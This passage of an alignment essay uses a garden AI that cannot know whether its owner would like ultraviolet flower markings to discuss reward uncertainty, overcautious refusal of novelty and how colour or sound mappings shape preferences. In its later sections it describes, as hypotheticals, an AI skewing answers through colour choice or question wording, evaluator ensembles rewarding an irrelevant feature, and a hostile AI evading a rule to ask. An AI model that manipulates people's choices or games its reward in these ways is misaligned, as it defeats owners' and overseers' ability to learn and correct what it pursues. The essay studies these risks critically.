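The members of an ensemble may agree for reasons unrelated to what people want. If training shrinks unused weights to 0, every member gives ultraviolet a weight of 0. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* avoid this by keeping each member's weights close to their own random starting values, but then the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the developers spread those values. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that members can confidently agree on the wrong ranking if they all reward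 the same irrelevant feature.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) shows that models can agree more even as their predictions get worse. The study trained three models to predict how a block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position grew to 2.8 times its previous size, but the models' disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, increased disagreement more than any change in friction did. The models had learned to ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions had no basis for differing when the floor changed.

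Khan and Šiljak got a better warning by comparing each prediction with what happened next. A garden AI could do this for visible flowers by checking which beds visitors preferred. It couldn't check a prediction of how much people would like ultraviolet if they could see it, because that reaction never occurs.

Newer preference models have not solved this problem. In *RewardUQ*, no method was consistently the best, and the researchers suspect that larger models are more overconfident. They tested only the uncertainty estimates, not whether using them in later training improves results. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better estimates from a method that calibrates them on examples similar to the training data. The paper acknowledges that these estimates may become unreliable if later examples are very different, as a bed with unfamiliar ultraviolet markings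 would be.

### The cost of refusing novelty

If the three weights are equally likely, an AI that picks garden A gives up 0.2 on average, and 0.8 if the owner would have loved ultraviolet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in an extreme case, where an AI might do anything that raises its incomplete score, however wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

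How much the AI refuses depends on the range of weights it considers. If the weight on ultraviolet could be anything from −W to +W, garden B's worst case is 1.0 − 3W, so the cautious planner accepts B only if W is below about 0.07. But if ultraviolet never varied in the photographs, the ratings can't determine W, and the developers would have to choose it as arbitrarily as they would have chosen a single weight.

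Caution also becomes much more restrictive as the number of features grows. Suppose a new bed differs from an existing one by 0.1 units in each of 10,000 statistics of leaf angle, and the weight on each statistic could be +0.001 or −0.001. In the worst case, every difference lowers the new bed's value, for a total loss of 1.0, which would outweigh almost any visible advantage. If the signs are random and independent, the total effect is typically only about 0.01. A worst-case planner could therefore reject nearly every new bed because of an extremely unlikely coincidence.

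It makes more sense to reserve this much caution for changes that could do serious or permanent harm, such as exposing people to carbon monoxide. A new flower bed needs less caution because an owner who dislikes it can usually dig it up the following spring.

Asking people could avoid some of the loss in value. If the AI could learn the true weight before planting, it would choose A when the weight is −0.2 and B otherwise. The average value would be about 1.13, compared with 1.0 for always choosing B and 0.8 for always choosing A. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

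Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep benefiting from an AI with an incomplete goal if they update the goal regularly. Their proof requires, among other things, that the AI neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can react. But people in their model observe the state of the world before each update, and the garden's owner cannot observe ultraviolet without help.

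### Turning ultraviolet into colour or sound

Sensory translation could provide that help. In a false-colour picture, software assigns a visible colour to light that people cannot see. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* describes an elaborate version. Researchers photograph a flower through five filters with an ultraviolet-sensitive camera and reconstruct the spectrum of light from each point. They then calculate how strongly that light would stimulate each of the bee's three types of receptor, and display the three signals as red, green and blue on a screen.

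Sonification turns measurements into sound. A Geiger counter, for example, clicks faster as radiation increases. The garden's owner could move a sensor over a petal and hear a higher note where the ultraviolet is stronger.

Someone has to choose which colours or sounds represent ultraviolet, and nothing about ultraviolet determines the choice. *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system* shows the same rainbow in false colours for several animals, with ultraviolet in blue for the mouse and honeybee but in magenta for the bird. The colours of infrared photographs also vary. *Just-beyond-human-vision photography* (Westgeest, 2024) describes pictures from the 1910s with snow-white leaves, recent ones by Richard Mosse in bright pink, and one by Martine Stig in a greyish pink that came from an arbitrary preset in her camera.

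Every choice also loses some information. Human eyes have three types of cone, so a picture can't add ultraviolet to the full range of visible colours without merging or omitting something. The honeybee version of the rainbow uses red to represent green light and leaves out red light. The bird version adds magenta to the ordinary picture to represent ultraviolet, so a magenta petal could be hard to distinguish from one that reflects ultraviolet.

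False colours still help people learn about flowers. *Bees, flowers and UV* argues that people need some way to visualise ultraviolet to understand flower colours, because a flower's colour depends on the viewer's eyes. But a picture that accurately shows the owner where the ultraviolet is can still be a poor guide to whether the owner would like it.

### How the mapping can change the answer

The choice of colours affects people's decisions even when the data stay the same. In *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation indicate a need for design*, Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021) asked experts and lay people to make decisions from maps in geography and neuroscience. Changing the colours influenced experts more than novices, and brain-imaging experts most of all. Developers therefore can't assume that botanists would judge ultraviolet pictures more consistently than other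 people.

Colours can also mislead people about quantities. *Affective Colormap Design for Accurate Visual Comprehension in Industrial Tomography* describes work by Karen Schloss and colleagues, who found that people tend to read darker or more opaque colours as larger amounts. If a picture shows strong ultraviolet as pale, the owner may think the strongest markings are the faintest. *True colours or red herrings* found that the popular rainbow colour scale matches the data poorly in one common kind of engineering plot. Other scales did better, but none was best for every purpose.

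Sound has the same problem. The psychologist Bruce Walker found that listeners generally match higher pitch to higher temperature but to smaller size. An owner who thinks of ultraviolet as a kind of heat may therefore take a high note to mean strong markings, while one who thinks of the size of the pattern may take it to mean small markings.

These studies measured judgments, not liking. Research on colour preferences suggests that liking would change too, since people tend to like blue and dislike dark yellow. The made-up example below assumes that the owner slightly likes the shape of the markings, which adds 0.2 to the marked bed's score whatever the colour. The display colour also raises or lowers the score, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the total into a probability of choosing the marked bed over an unmarked one.

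| Colour used for ultraviolet | Effect of the colour | Total difference in score | Chance of choosing the marked bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | +0.5 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Grey | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Dark yellow | −0.7 | −0.5 | 38% |

The marked bed wins in blue and loses in dark yellow, although the petals are the same. If the AI averaged the results, the answer would depend on how many blues and yellows the developers had included. An AI that preferred one answer could get it by choosing the right colour.

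Developers could test for this by first swapping the colours, as with the infrared contact lenses. If the owner's preference stays the same across several colours, they could try a sound or a vibrating wristband, in case the owner just likes detailed pictures.

They could also colour some petals with invented patterns as decoys, and tell the owner that these don't correspond to anything real. If the owner likes the decoys just as much, the preference is probably for decoration on a screen. Asking again after a few weeks would also help, because people may come to value a signal once they learn to use it, as some wearers of the north-pointing belt seem to have done.

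A preference that passes all these tests would have some value, but it might concern only what the translations have in common, such as the shape of the markings or the knowledge that bees can see them. The owner could love the shape in every version and still find the petals garish when seeing them with an extra type of receptor in the eye.

### Whether a well-motivated AI only needs to ask

Someone still has to decide which translation to show the owner and how to word the question. Rohin Shah, who led the vase experiments, has argued that a well-motivated AI could handle this without first solving value extrapolation. It would explain the options and their consequences clearly, then ask people what they prefer. If their answer depended on the wording, the AI would ask them how they want the question asked.

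In a reply to Shah, Stuart Armstrong considers the approach potentially powerful and compares it to a scaled-up version of informed consent, but he thinks it assumes much of what it is supposed to avoid. A hostile AI would look for ways around the rule that it must ask. An AI whose only goal was to follow the rule could be just as dangerous, since it might fill the universe with imitation humans who constantly give it feedback. The approach therefore depends heavily on the AI being well motivated, and Armstrong thinks this requires it to understand more about human values than people usually assume.

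The AI also has to determine when to ask. In Armstrong's example, asking whether to move six centimetres to the right is usually pointless, but it is vitally important if a cat is between the AI and the wall. The garden AI registers thousands of features and can't ask about all of them. To choose the right questions, it needs some information about what the owner might care about, which is part of what it is asking to find out.

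People's answers may depend on how the AI words the question. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. Only 22% chose the same option when it was described as letting 400 die. The garden AI could ask whether the owner would like hidden patterns that bees enjoy, or whether the owner wants to pay for markings nobody will see. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they would probably get different answers.

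A very capable AI could exploit this on purpose. In a related argument, Armstrong imagines an AI that explains a plan in an ordinary-looking video whose colour scheme happens to hypnotise the viewer into agreeing. The garden AI might get agreement without hypnosis, just by showing the markings in blue.

Defenders of asking reply that people help each other without solving these problems. Alice can help Bob, and ask him sensible questions, without knowing what he would want after ideal reflection. They think she could even help an alien if she first learned how it thinks and was very careful in the meantime. Armstrong doubts this for a sufficiently strange alien, because Alice would interpret its answers using human assumptions.

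The defenders' reply is convincing for many ordinary choices. Alice doesn't need a theory of value to ask Bob whether he wants his roses replaced, and an honest AI could do the same. It could also tell the owner that the answer changed with the colours and the wording, and let the owner decide which version to trust. The owner might then reasonably say that the bees matter, the markings don't, and the roses should stay.

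But asking the owner again doesn't help if the owner wants to know whether the petals would be beautiful to someone who could see ultraviolet as a colour. The owner would be guessing from blue or grey pictures.
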